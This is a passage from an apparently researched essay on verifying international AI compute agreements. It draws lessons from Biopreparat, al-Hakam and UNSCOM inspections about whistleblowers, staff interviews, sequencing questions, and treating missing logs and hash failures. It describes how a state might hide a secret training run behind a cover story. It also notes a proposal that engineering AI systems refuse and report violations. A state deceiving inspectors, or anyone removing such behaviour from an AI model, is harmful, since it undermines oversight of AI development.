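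Rewards might persuade more people to speak. Baker and colleagues report that the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their information leads to, and that it awarded about $600 million in 2023. But money in a foreign bank is little use to an engineer who cannot leave the country. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum or refugee status. That offer would only work if it included the person's family and a right to leave, and a state planning to cheat would resist both.

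Protection across borders would depend mostly on the treaty, because one country's whistleblower law does not bind another country's police. The treaty could forbid punishing anyone for reporting within the agreed limits, and could let inspectors meet interviewees again to see whether they were still free and employed. A state could still invent another charge or, after signing, pass a secrecy law like Russia's on the Soviet weapons program. The treaty would need to treat passing such a law as a breach in itself.

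Inspectors should treat a whistleblower's account, like Vladimir Pasechnik's of Biopreparat, as a lead to check, because someone hoping for asylum or a reward has a reason to exaggerate.

Compartmentalization limits what any one person can report, as Biopreparat's levels of secrecy did. A careful state could restrict knowledge of a secret training run to a few loyal engineers and tell everyone else that the chips were serving a chatbot. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state might succeed at this. Automation makes it easier, because a project with fewer engineers has fewer possible witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be required to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them, though the people running the project might remove that behavior.

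But an employee does not have to know the secret to contradict the cover story. A technician may not know what a cluster was computing but remember that it ran hot every night in May, when the declaration lists it as idle. Someone on the chatbot's support desk knows roughly how many customers it has. An accountant knows whether the company bought electricity for 9,000 chips or 20,000. Interviewers should ask employees what they know from their own work and compare the answers with the declaration.

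Honest employees sometimes misremember dates, so small disagreements between their accounts are weak evidence of a cover story. Close agreement may also be weak evidence that the explanation is true if the staff have rehearsed, as they had at al-Hakam. Questions about details that a rehearsal would not have covered, such as what broke down last winter and who repaired it, are more likely to distinguish real memories from prepared answers.

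### An order for the questions

The weapons cases suggest a sequence for questioning a state about its chips.

1. Inspectors should get the explanation before they reveal their evidence, so that the state cannot adjust its figures to fit, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing. A state should have to declare its chip-hours, utilisation and token counts before it learns what the chip makers and power companies have reported. It will already know what the meters on its own premises show, so secrecy is most useful for records from elsewhere.

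2. They should then work out what else must be true if the explanation is. A real chatbot has busy and quiet hours that follow its users' waking day. It also gets complaints when it fails, and somebody must have planned for it before buying the chips. Inspectors should write down how likely each of these would be under the rival explanation before they look, because almost any finding can seem to fit afterward.

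3. They should seek records from people who had no reason to expect the dispute, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's suppliers. For AI, the records could come from chip sellers, builders, banks and foreign cloud companies.

4. They should keep a dated record of every version of the explanation. Some changes are innocent, as al-Hakam's growing list of products could have been. A change deserves the most suspicion when it contradicts an earlier fact and comes only after the inspectors have produced evidence against that fact.

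5. Both sides should agree before the first inspection on what will happen if records are missing. Otherwise governments may treat any gap as proof of hidden work, as many did with Iraq's records in 2003.

One fair rule for missing computer logs would be to count the unexplained chip time toward the state's training limit. A state that lost its records could then do less training, but nobody would have to declare it guilty. A small allowance could cover gaps caused by power cuts and broken disks. For the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, an allowance of 1% of chip time over 90 days would be enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, which is below even the strictest limit that researchers have proposed.

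Cankaya sees a similar need when a technical check fails. A hash may not match because someone cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. The checks won't deter a state that can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every malfunction as a violation would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning and proposes that the two sides agree on increasingly intrusive steps that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft leaves readers to work out what those steps should be.

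### How far the comparison with weapons inspections holds

This kind of inquiry may be too slow for AI. Iraq kept up its story about al-Hakam for four years, and a state could train several generations of models in that time. Automatic monitoring solves part of the problem, since hashes can preserve the evidence as the work happens and a power monitor can raise an alarm within seconds. But inspectors doubted Iraq's story about al-Hakam on their first visit, and most of the delay came afterward. An AI agreement would therefore need deadlines for answering questions, and perhaps a rule that disputed chips stay switched off until the state has answered.

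The companies that own most advanced AI chips also differ from al-Hakam and Biopreparat, which belonged to the state. A government may not know what a private company is doing, and may lack the legal power to make it open its files. But a company's investors, auditors and customers keep records that a secret state factory would not have. Their independence would be of little use if the government ordered the company to lie. Cankaya plans for that case by treating a government and all its companies as a single opponent. The simplest legal answer is to make each government responsible for the companies on its territory, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

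Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than it was for fermenters. An inspector who walks through a vaccine plant may learn something useful to a competitor, but someone who copied a model's parameters would have the whole product. Hashes and isolated machines are meant to let inspectors check the work without seeing it, and if they work, an AI company might reveal less than a drug company does in an ordinary inspection. Until engineers have built these systems and tried hard to break them, companies have good reason to refuse such checks.

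Governments also have no agreed list of forbidden AI work, and they have not agreed that any particular training run is wrong. Inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, knew they were looking for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of banned microbes either, but its members agreed on the purpose they were banning. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deals only with whether a data center did anything undeclared, not with what work should be permitted. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, because inspectors can check whether an account is true before anyone decides what to ban. Governments could meanwhile test the methods on voluntary declarations. But if a state truthfully declared an alarming training run that no rule forbade, inspectors could only confirm that it had taken place.
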